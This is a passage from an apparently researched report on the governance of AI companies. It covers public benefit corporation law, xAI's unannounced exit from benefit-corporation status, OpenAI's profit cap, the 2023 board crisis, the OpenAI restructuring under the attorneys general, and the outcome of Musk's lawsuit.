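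Shareholders may have had nothing to complain about, but they would also have little to gain from such a suit, since a company that neglects the public to make more money is usually making it for them. They would probably also lose the suit. According to Simmerman and colleagues, Cook read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, which roughly means giving up the company's assets for far less than they are worth. A board that sets safety aside to earn more is not wasting assets in that sense.

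The ruling gives some support to Rieback's fear that the form shelters management from investors, because directors won a dispute about price by using a protection that only PBCs have. However, Simmerman and colleagues add that Cook suggested the committee's process would have survived closer scrutiny, and that the claims would probably have failed under a newer Delaware law that covers all corporations. PBC status may therefore have made no difference to the result. That possibility is closer to Luke Fletcher's reading of the law.

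### The right to refuse

Defenders say the point of the form is to let directors refuse a profitable but harmful course, as in Gadinis's example of Musk's high bid for Twitter. Cook's ruling supports this argument. As Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarized it, PBC directors "can and must" weigh other interests when they sell control. If Twitter had been a PBC, an informed and disinterested board could have refused Musk, and shareholders who sued over the lost premium would probably have failed. An AI developer's board could likewise reject a rich buyer that it thought would be reckless with the technology.

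Outside takeovers, PBC status gives directors less extra legal protection than it appears to, because directors of ordinary companies already have a lot of freedom. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision unless there is fraud or self-dealing. Thomas Joo, one of several law professors whose criticisms Dorff answers, argues that this makes the supposed duty to maximize profit unenforceable and the PBC form unnecessary. If Joo is right, the board of an ordinary AI company could delay a dangerous model for a year with little legal risk. Joo also worries that the form does harm, because it gives a false impression of reform when enforcement is weak, and because directors of ordinary companies may conclude from its existence that they are not allowed to consider anyone but shareholders.

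Dorff agrees that courts seldom enforce the duty to maximize profit. But lawyers still cite it when they advise directors, and companies often behave as if it were fully enforceable, so a different rule would change the advice directors get. He describes the PBC laws as imperfect tools for enforcement but "excellent reinforcement tools" for companies that sincerely want to serve a purpose. PBC status helps these companies attract employees, investors and customers who share the purpose and may object if the company abandons it.

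This account of how a weak law could still affect behaviour is plausible, but it depends on sincerity at the start and on people inside and around the company having some other source of power, such as the ability to quit or take their business elsewhere. Dorff accepts that there is "a significant risk" of what he calls purpose washing.

### What listed PBCs show

Listed PBCs such as Lemonade and Warby Parker show at least that stock-market investors will put up with the form. Veeva is more interesting because it listed as an ordinary company in 2013, so it had to win over shareholders who had bought conventional stock. Ortutay notes that shareholders generally don't prefer the form because it gives the board more power.

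James Park, another of the professors in Dorff's exchange, found that most PBCs that had gone public in recent years were trading below their initial price. Two of them, the biotechnology company Zymergen and the indoor farming business AppHarvest, went bankrupt within a few years of listing. Investors had also brought federal class actions against about a quarter of the listed PBCs in Dorff's book. Without a comparison with ordinary companies that listed at the same time, we can't tell from these figures whether the PBC form was to blame. They do suggest that PBCs face the same pressure from investors as other companies, which was Park's concern.

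A little evidence suggests that PBCs behave better than ordinary companies. Patrick Corrigan compared what listed PBCs and similar ordinary companies disclosed about their workforces. Disclosure was poor in both groups, but the PBCs did better on several topics, including employee engagement and the board's oversight of staff matters. Better disclosure is much less demanding than giving up a large profit, however. Companies that sell glasses or insurance also seldom have to choose between mission and business on the scale that a developer of a dangerous AI model might, so even a perfect record at these companies would be weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

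### Proposed repairs

Marquis would make PBCs write specific, measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents and tie bonuses and promotions to them. An AI company's goals might cover the safety of its models, bias in their outputs and the carbon footprint of training. Each company would have a chief ethics officer who could halt or change a product plan. It would publish a detailed report every year, and independent experts would audit the data and the company's governance.

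AI companies could adopt most of this without new legislation. Section 366 already lets a PBC use its charter or bylaws to require itself to publish its statement and obtain outside certification. Checking whether a company has done so is therefore an easy way to test how seriously it takes its PBC status.

The four states in Murray's study already required yearly public reports, but companies ignored the requirement because they faced almost no consequences. A new reporting law would therefore need a penalty and an official willing to impose it. Marquis's plan also leaves the third objection largely unanswered, since none of the proposals would let people harmed by an AI company enforce its mission in court.

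Some of the scholars Dorff answers want stricter rules. Dana Brakman Reiser points to Britain's community interest companies, which limit the dividends they can pay to investors. She concedes that such limits may prevent a company from raising enough capital to grow, which would be a serious drawback for AI developers that need many billions of dollars. Brett McDonnell would accept far fewer PBCs in exchange for much stronger enforcement. Dorff thinks such proposals are premature. He argues that strict rules could tie sincere companies up in meritless lawsuits and leave too few PBCs to affect the wider economy. His argument is fair for thousands of small businesses experimenting with a new form, but it is weaker for a handful of AI companies, where a single bad decision could affect a great many people.

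McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, doubt that the PBC form can do much by itself. Writing when OpenAI was planning to leave nonprofit control, they predicted that PBC status would be "a fig leaf". They think purposes, duties and disclosure will barely restrain a company whose real motive is profit, and that who chooses the directors matters more. They also stress that a cautious company may achieve little if its competitors don't slow down.

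One proposal is for governments to use regulation to reward stronger governance structures. A well-governed AI developer might face less frequent safety inspections, get preference for government contracts, or gain access to a shared pool of patents and trade secrets. At the extreme, a federal regulator could license AI developers, dictate how they are governed, and withdraw the licence of any that behaved unsafely. Companies with stronger governance would then no longer lose ground to rivals without it.

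But rewards of this kind also make an empty structure more valuable. McDonnell and Rozenshtein say that perhaps the greatest risk of unusual corporate forms is that regulators might relax because a company looks well governed. They propose that officials vet the structures and possibly appoint one or two directors, or at least an observer, to the boards of AI companies. They would not give the government a majority, but one or two seats would let regulators see what a board was deciding and have some say in it without running the company.

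## What does xAI's dropped benefit-corporation status show?

A regulator that wanted to reward AI companies for their corporate form would first have to know each company's form. Even xAI's own lawyers were getting its form wrong a year after it changed.

xAI incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's online business portal. It became a benefit corporation the following month by amending its charter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), and by 9 May 2024 it had quietly amended the charter again to end that status. The change became widely known only on 25 August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relates. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology,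 or LASST, a nonprofit that uses the courts and public advocacy to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology, had dug up the filings.

### What Nevada's law required

xAI's stated purpose, to create a material positive impact on society and the environment, was less of a commitment than it sounded. The wording comes from the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), which gives every benefit corporation in the state the same purpose. A company can add a specific benefit of its own, such as improving human health, and can declare that this benefit takes priority. But Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups* and other press accounts of the charter mention only the general purpose. Nothing in that wording is about AI, let alone its safety.

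Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the environment and the communities where the company has facilities. As in Delaware, they don't have to put any of these ahead of the others unless the company has declared a priority.

The reporting duty is more demanding. Every year the company must send shareholders a benefit report and post it on its website. The public version can omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The report must assess the company's social and environmental performance against an independent organisation's standard. The company can make this assessment itself, although The Decoder wrongly said that an outsider must. The directors must also state whether, in their opinion, the company materially failed to pursue its purpose, and if so, how. Nobody has to audit the report,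 but these requirements are still stricter than Delaware's.

Nevada also lets a few more people sue. A single director can sue over a neglected purpose or a missing report, as can a shareholder with 2% of any class of shares or anyone the charter authorises. People living near a data centre can sue only if the charter authorises them. Neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create a public benefit, so a successful plaintiff could win little more than a court order and legal costs.

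To give up the status, a company needs the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares, including shares that normally carry no vote. Delaware requires only a simple majority. If xAI followed the law, its main investors must have agreed to the change, or at least known about it. Nobody outside the company had a say, because only shareholders vote.

### The missing report

There is no sign that xAI ever published a benefit report. The law gives companies 120 days from the end of their financial year to produce one, or until they send shareholders any other annual report. If xAI's financial year matched the calendar year, the 120 days for its first report ended on 29 April 2024, at most ten days before it dropped its benefit-corporation status.

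xAI could have ignored its duty to report at almost no risk, as most of the companies in Murray's count of benefit reports had done, so it may not have dropped its benefit-corporation status to avoid reporting. The timing might equally be a coincidence, or the approaching deadline might have prompted someone to ask why the company was a benefit corporation at all.

### How the old label survived

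Nevada requires a benefit corporation to state on the face of its share certificates that it is one, but the same chapter of state law does not require a company to tell the public when it gives up that status. Anyone can find the amendment ending the status in the state's records, but few people recheck a company's filings once they think they know what kind of company it is.

Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. xAI joined the case as a plaintiff in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed that November. From then on, as the Future of Life Institute points out, xAI told the court it was a Nevada benefit corporation, although it had dropped that status six months before the filing.

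OpenAI's lawyers didn't notice that xAI had dropped its benefit-corporation status. Their answer and counterclaims of April 2025 described xAI as "a public benefit corporation formed under the laws of Nevada" (OpenAI, 2025), even though the change would have strongly supported their accusation that Musk was pretending to represent the public. The following month, Fortune (2025) listed xAI with Anthropic among AI companies that had chosen the form.

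On 22 May 2025 Marc Toberoff, who represented both Musk and xAI, filed the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which again called xAI a benefit corporation. In July, Marquis made the same mistake in an article attacking the benefit-corporation form. Some people kept making it after CNBC's report. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, an article about OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, listed xAI among the PBCs under the name "GrokAI".

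The May 2025 filing has a fairly innocent explanation. According to a footnote, the court had limited what the plaintiffs could change, so they carried over most of the text from the November complaint. That doesn't excuse the November complaint, because even if Toberoff relied on old records, xAI was his client and should have known its own legal status.

xAI also used the label to present its motives for suing. The complaint calls xAI a public benefit corporation and says, in the same sentence, that it was suing so that AI development "proceeds in a safe and responsible manner". xAI was therefore claiming credit for a commitment it had already given up. This is the closest thing in the case to governance-washing, whether or not anyone intended it.

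Benefit-corporation status probably gained xAI very little. A jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and nothing suggests that xAI's corporate form mattered to the case.

Benefit-corporation status had not won xAI much admiration in the press either. The Information, a technology news site, brought it to public notice around the end of 2023, and Gizmodo responded by mocking AI start-ups for "weird" structures that supposedly benefit society. ImpactAlpha credited Musk with making xAI "legally accountable" to people other than shareholders, but mistakenly placed the company in Delaware. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* presented xAI as typical of a trend towards putting social impact alongside profit. That article mentions OpenAI's reported plan to become a benefit corporation, so it probably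 appeared after xAI had dropped the status.

### What critics concluded

LASST concluded from the filings that organising AI companies, including OpenAI, as PBCs "is not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems". LASST was not a neutral observer, since it had helped to organise the Not For Private Gain campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. But its evidence was a public record, and nobody seems to have disputed it.

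Others contrasted xAI's decision with Musk's complaints about OpenAI, and his trial testimony in April 2026 sharpened the contrast. Musk told the court that being a nonprofit had given OpenAI a "halo effect", and that it was wrong to benefit from that association and then switch to a for-profit model, as Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI* (2026) reported. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about the company's safety practices, Musk replied that it couldn't be safe because it sought a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The next day he agreed that xAI was also a for-profit business. Asked why he had never founded a nonprofit to pursue advanced AI, he answered that he had already created OpenAI and saw no reason to create another. Local News Matters called this his best moment under cross-examination.

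The accusation of hypocrisy is only partly fair. *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (The Star, 2026) quotes Musk's testimony that there is "nothing wrong with having a for-profit organization, you just can't steal a charity". xAI was never a charity, since it raised money from investors who expected a return, and Nevada law allowed it to give up benefit-corporation status by a vote. By that distinction, Musk did nothing wrong. The accusation is fairer when it rests on the remark about the halo, because xAI kept using the benefit-corporation label after dropping the status.

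Critics also linked the change to xAI's data centre in Memphis, implying that the company dropped its duty to the environment just before it started to pollute there. TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* noted that xAI began running gas turbines for the data centre soon after the change, without the pollution controls it had promised.

### Did the status ever constrain xAI?

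As a benefit corporation, xAI could probably have run the same turbines. Its directors would have had to consider the local environment and community, but could still have decided that getting the data centre working quickly mattered more. A director or a large shareholder could have sued, but nothing suggests that any of them wanted to.

Memphis lost information about xAI's environmental performance. A report for 2024 would have been due around the end of April 2025. It would have had to assess that performance against an independent organisation's standard, and xAI's directors would have had to state their opinion of it in the report. Residents could have used the report against the company in public hearings or in the press, even though they had no right to sue. This assumes that xAI would have written the report.

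It is hard to judge from xAI's earlier conduct whether the status made a difference. xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year and had a chatbot on the market for only the last six months. There is no known case from those months of the company rejecting or delaying a plan for the sake of its public purpose, and no clear case of it overriding that purpose for profit. The turbines came later, and there is no similar decision from the benefit-corporation period to compare them with. The record therefore does not show that xAI's conduct changed after May 2024, but it is too short to rule out that the status had some effect.

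The law is better evidence, because it left almost every decision to the directors and gave outsiders no way to replace them. An episode in OpenAI's counterclaims suggests that Musk had long understood this. According to OpenAI, in 2017 he was demanding to be chief executive of its planned for-profit company, own most of it and control most of the board. That September his wealth manager registered a Delaware PBC for the purpose. OpenAI made these claims while fighting Musk in court, so they call for some caution. If they are accurate, Musk saw no conflict between the PBC form and control by one person, which the law allows.

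### What a defender could reply

Neither xAI nor Musk appears to have explained the exit. A defender of benefit-corporation status could still argue that a company has no reason to drop it unless it is a burden. Leaving took some effort, since it required an amended charter and the consent of two-thirds of every class of shareholders. xAI may have found the yearly report a nuisance, or its directors may have worried about lawsuits. The Decoder had reported that xAI planned to raise at least $1 billion, and new investors may have preferred an ordinary company. Nevada also requires the same two-thirds vote before a benefit corporation can sell most of its assets or enter a merger that would end its status, so leaving made later deals simpler.

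Any of these would mean that the status had some binding force, but they are guesses, and they don't help the defenders much. If the status was a burden to xAI, the company dropped it within about a year and put nothing of similar strength in its place. A constraint that the controlling shareholders can remove when it becomes inconvenient may still improve decisions when little is at stake, but it can't be relied on in the cases that worry people about AI.

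A second reply is that one company's exit is weak evidence about the others. This is right about the parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures that xAI never had. No nonprofit or trust helped choose xAI's directors, so xAI had no mission guardians who could object, and its case can't show whether such guardians would hold out. LASST's conclusion is sound for PBC status on its own, but it doesn't show that everything OpenAI and Anthropic have added to that status is equally weak.

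The secrecy would also be hard to repeat at a listed company. Anthropic would now have to ask its shareholders publicly to approve dropping the status, as Allbirds did, and journalists would read the proposal before the vote. A private company can still drop it quietly, as xAI did. States could fix this with a simple rule requiring a company that leaves the form to announce it on its website and notify the courts where it has pending cases.

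### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI took over Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and TipRanks reported that the merger did not bring back the benefit-corporation status. On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, had acquired xAI in order to build data centres in space. SpaceX was then planning a stock-market listing that would value it at more than $1 trillion, according to Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. At the trial that April, Local News Matters reported, Musk's testimony confirmed that both SpaceX and xAI were for-profit businesses.

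The old status would have meant even less inside SpaceX. Nevada allows owners of 5% of a parent company to sue over a subsidiary's public-benefit duties, but 5% of SpaceX, at a valuation of $1 trillion, is $50 billion. As xAI's only shareholder, SpaceX could also have ended the status by itself.

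## Did OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control bind it?

xAI's shareholders could end its benefit-corporation status by a vote, but OpenAI's owners never had that freedom. Because OpenAI began as a charity, charity law governs its purpose and assets, and state officials can enforce that law. OpenAI has since managed to remove its profit cap, but when it tried to end its nonprofit's control of the business, it failed.

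### How the profit cap worked

Under the 100-times cap that OpenAI set in 2019, a first-round investor who put in $1 billion could receive up to $100 billion, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If it was right, most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated a separate profit cap with each investor, so the well-known 100-times figure did not apply to all of them. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of the first round and that later investors had different caps. By 2021 the multiples for new investors had reportedly fallen to single digits. In *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman therefore thought it more accurate to call OpenAI "a company that tends to negotiate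 profit caps with investors" than a capped-profit company.

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the profit cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when Stein-Perlman wrote about it. At that rate, the limit on a $1 billion first-round investment would rise from $100 billion to about $619 billion in ten years.

Letting a cap rise can be reasonable, because investors who wait longer usually expect a larger return. But 20% a year is far above normal inflation, and few investments grow that fast for long. A stake that was below its cap in 2025 and then grew by less than 20% a year would never have reached it.

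The nonprofit's directors controlled the company, so they and the investors could presumably change the caps together. Investors had no reason to refuse a higher cap, but the nonprofit stood to lose money from one, and inside the company only its own board could protect it. OpenAI sensibly allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI also warned in its 2019 announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". The company's operating agreement was private, so the public had to learn of the 20% rise from the press.

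### What the cap was worth

There is no sign that the cap ever limited a payout. In 2019 OpenAI hoped to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and only then work out how to make a return. It removed the cap in October 2025, while it was still raising huge sums from investors.

The cap mattered to investors, though. According to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Japanese investment group SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped company with an uncapped one. This suggests that SoftBank thought returns could reach the cap.

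The early worry that hardly any investment returns a hundredfold also looks weaker now. In December 2026 OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, a stake bought when the company was worth $12.5 billion would have grown a hundredfold, ignoring dilution from shares issued since. Investors with single-digit caps would have reached their limits much sooner.

In exchange for its claim on returns above the caps, the nonprofit got its 26% stake and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the company's valuation reaches a certain milestone. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion (the real total is not public). If the business produced $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, but a 26% stake would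 bring it $312 billion. If the business produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but the stake would bring it only $2.6 trillion. The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount if the business produces about $1.35 trillion.

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI is moderately successful. It does much worse if AI produces more wealth than any company has ever made, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for. The attorneys general of Delaware and California considered the price when they reviewed the exchange. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it, and California's agreed not to object partly on the basis that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

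### The board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board tested its control of the business in November 2023. The directors chose their own successors and did not answer to investors. OpenAI told investors at the start of their paperwork that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman left the same day. Microsoft, which owned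 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, learned of the decision only minutes in advance.

No investor could vote to reverse the dismissal, so investors and staff used other kinds of pressure. Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pushed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission", according to a New York Times account that Fried and Reiter cite.

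On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

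The directors could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make employees work for the replacement. Most of OpenAI's value lay in people who could leave within days, and its largest investor was ready to hire them. Many employees also had a financial interest in the company's growth, because OpenAI had created its for-profit arm partly to offer them something like start-up shares. The staff revolt fits the Harvard Law Review chapter's suggestion that traditional shareholders may not be the main source of amoral drift.

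The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that nonprofit control was only ever for show. Unlike the boards in Westphal and Zajac's studies that left their incentive plans unused, OpenAI's directors used their main power, firing a popular chief executive at the risk of destroying the company, and Fried and Reiter criticize them for doing too much.

It is less clear that the dismissal was a contest between the mission and profit. Stokel-Walker writes that an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Press reports at the time gave safety a larger role. They described directors who worried that Altman was rushing products to market, and a dispute between Altman and Toner over a paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The board had also learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

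These explanations overlap, because directors can't judge whether a product is safe if they can't trust what they are told about it. But if the review is right, the crisis is only indirect evidence of what would happen if the board blocked a dangerous model. Employees rallied to Altman when the board made a vague complaint about his candour, but they might have been more divided if it had cited a specific danger.

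### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 Altman told staff that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year. OpenAI confirmed this publicly in late December, saying that its unusual structure was making it harder to raise money (Fortune, 2024). The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit would keep a "significant" shareholding but lose control.

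OpenAI's board was supposed to guard the mission, but it was planning to give up its power over the business. The plan would probably have gone through if the decision had been up to the board and the investors alone.

Because OpenAI was still a charity, state attorneys general also had a say in the outcome. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority over OpenAI because it held charitable assets in his state. Lawfare pointed out that the outcome would depend on how these two officials interpreted OpenAI's founding articles.

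In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and told employees that it had spoken with "civic leaders" and the attorneys general's offices. Jennings's office said more directly, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. However, ten days after its announcement, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

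Not For Private Gain also criticized the May plan, arguing that directors of the new PBC would no longer have a primary duty to put the charitable mission first. The 2019 company had made that commitment, but ordinary PBC directors only have to balance the mission against other interests. The attorneys general partly addressed this objection in the final terms, which they accepted in October 2025.

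| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Control of the business | Nonprofit | Nonprofit loses control | Nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation |
| What directors must put first | OpenAI's mission | Nothing; they balance several interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise they balance |

The failure of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control is the defenders' best evidence that a mission-bound structure can hold. OpenAI's leaders had announced the plan and had a strong financial reason to carry it out. They could not, because OpenAI could change its legal form only by satisfying officials it had not chosen.

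But the structure survived mostly because of charity law and two elected attorneys general, not because of the people inside OpenAI who were responsible for its mission. A company that has never been a charity can't count on an attorney general to protect its mission in the same way, however carefully it writes its charter.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The OpenAI Foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It must also approve any change to the company's stated mission, any sale of the company or its material assets, and any new class of shares that could vote on directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, but the Foundation chooses the replacements, so Fried and Reiter think this power will matter little.

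On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an AI model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

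Some of the most useful terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware's PBC law requires only a private statement every two years. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes.

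The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's directors decide whether to give them up, "if ever". California would get notice of a change of control, and so have time to go to court, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. The directors could therefore try again to end the nonprofit's control, as they planned in 2024. Charity law would still be an obstacle, but the outcome would depend heavily on who the two attorneys general were by then and how much they cared.

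Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported harsher criticism from others, who thought the deal had many gaps.

### The same people on both boards

The most serious weakness in the October 2025 terms is that they let nearly the same people run the Foundation and the company. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Altman, the company's chief executive, was one of the seven, so he was also a director of the charity that chooses the company's directors.

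The Foundation is supposed to overrule the company if the company neglects the mission. Because the two boards overlap so much, the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. They would also have already heard the commercial case for whatever the company wanted to do, which raises Ellen Aprill's worry about people being dazzled by potential profits.

OpenAI says that the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the 2023 board did not know enough about the company it supervised, and directors who attend the company's meetings are less likely to be surprised by a major product launch. But Kolter's position shows that a director can be well informed without a seat on the company's board.

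The attorneys general evidently saw the problem, because they required the Foundation to have a second director outside the company's board within a year. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who can observe the company's board meetings but not vote, according to Stokel-Walker. This appears to meet Delaware's version of the condition. California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which a strict reader could take to mean someone already serving in October 2025. Either way, two directors are a small minority on the Foundation's board. The memorandum also requires yearly training to remind people who sit on both boards that their duties are to the mission, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

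A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies.

Outsiders can't easily tell how any of this works in practice. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little. The memorandum, for example, defines the safety committee's authority by referring to a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but not to the public, and Fried and Reiter note that the committee's full powers are undisclosed. An undisclosed clause could make the committee stronger or weaker than it looks. Altman or someone he designates makes ordinary release decisions.

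### The missing word "safe"

The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit was once to build AGI that "is safe and benefits all of humanity". The company's 2025 charter omits "safe" and gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's 2015 mission was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but it dropped those words when it took on investors in 2019.

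The loss of "safe" (or "safely", in some versions) from OpenAI's mission is fairly weak evidence of the company's priorities when taken alone, though critics treat it as a sign of them. OpenAI has worded its mission in several ways, and its 2019 announcement already stated it without the word, adding that the company would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The 2025 charter also mentions safety just after the mission, but only to say that the company "may" support efforts to develop the technology safely.

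The wording could still matter in a dispute. The charter tells directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. If the mission required safe AI, a director who wanted to release a risky model would have to argue that it was safe enough. Under the shorter version, the director could argue that the model's benefits to humanity outweigh its dangers. That argument might sometimes be right, but it is easier to make, and a director who wants to keep up with competitors will probably find it persuasive.

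### Safeguards that respond to the wrong events

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog published, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts that OpenAI's structure creates "real friction" but argues that it "fires on the wrong triggers". The title refers to OpenAI's reversal of the purpose of public benefit corporation law. Legislators wrote that law for profit-making companies that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI already had a public purpose and used the form to make profit-seeking legitimate.

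Goldblatt thinks this reversal makes three parts of the law work badly. PBC law shields directors who depart from a company's usual aim. In an ordinary company, that protects directors who give up some profit to do good, but at OpenAI, whose usual aim was the mission, it protects directors who give up some of the mission to make money. The rule that excuses directors from paying damages then covers the decisions that most need policing. Finally, because the mission of benefiting humanity is so broad and profit is now also a legitimate aim, a court has no definite standard for judging directors' choices.

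The special rule for safety and security answers part of this, because directors can't trade safety for profit once they recognise a safety question. Goldblatt's stronger point is that some decisions never reach directors as safety questions. A company might move computing power from safety research to products a little at a time, or gradually make its chatbot more habit-forming. Amoral drift usually happens through steps like these, which need not involve releasing a dangerous model, selling the company or rewriting the mission, and so wouldn't clearly trigger a safeguard. Goldblatt also lists two other risks that the structure can't handle: executives who act without consulting anyone, and governments whose demands a private company can't refuse.

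Goldblatt uses Anthropic's confrontation with the US Department of Defense in February 2026 as a test. OpenAI had the more elaborate governance but did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic did resist, at great commercial risk. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of the companies' leaders rather than to corporate form.

Two companies are weak evidence for that conclusion. They differed in many ways besides their leaders and legal forms, and OpenAI may have objected in private. The episode does show that an elaborate structure does not guarantee that a company will resist, which is enough to support Goldblatt's main argument. Goldblatt still thinks corporate structure can make failures visible and costly, so that regulators have something to act on. The attorneys general's conditions partly support this view, since the public reports and advance notices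 are mostly ways to alert outsiders that something is going wrong.

### What the jury decided about Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk wanted a court to go much further than the attorneys general had. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

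On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). Musk had three years to bring his claims, and the jury decided that he had known about the conduct he complained of before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed the case (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the claims.

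The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. OpenAI denied that they had, arguing that the money came without conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also never considered whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

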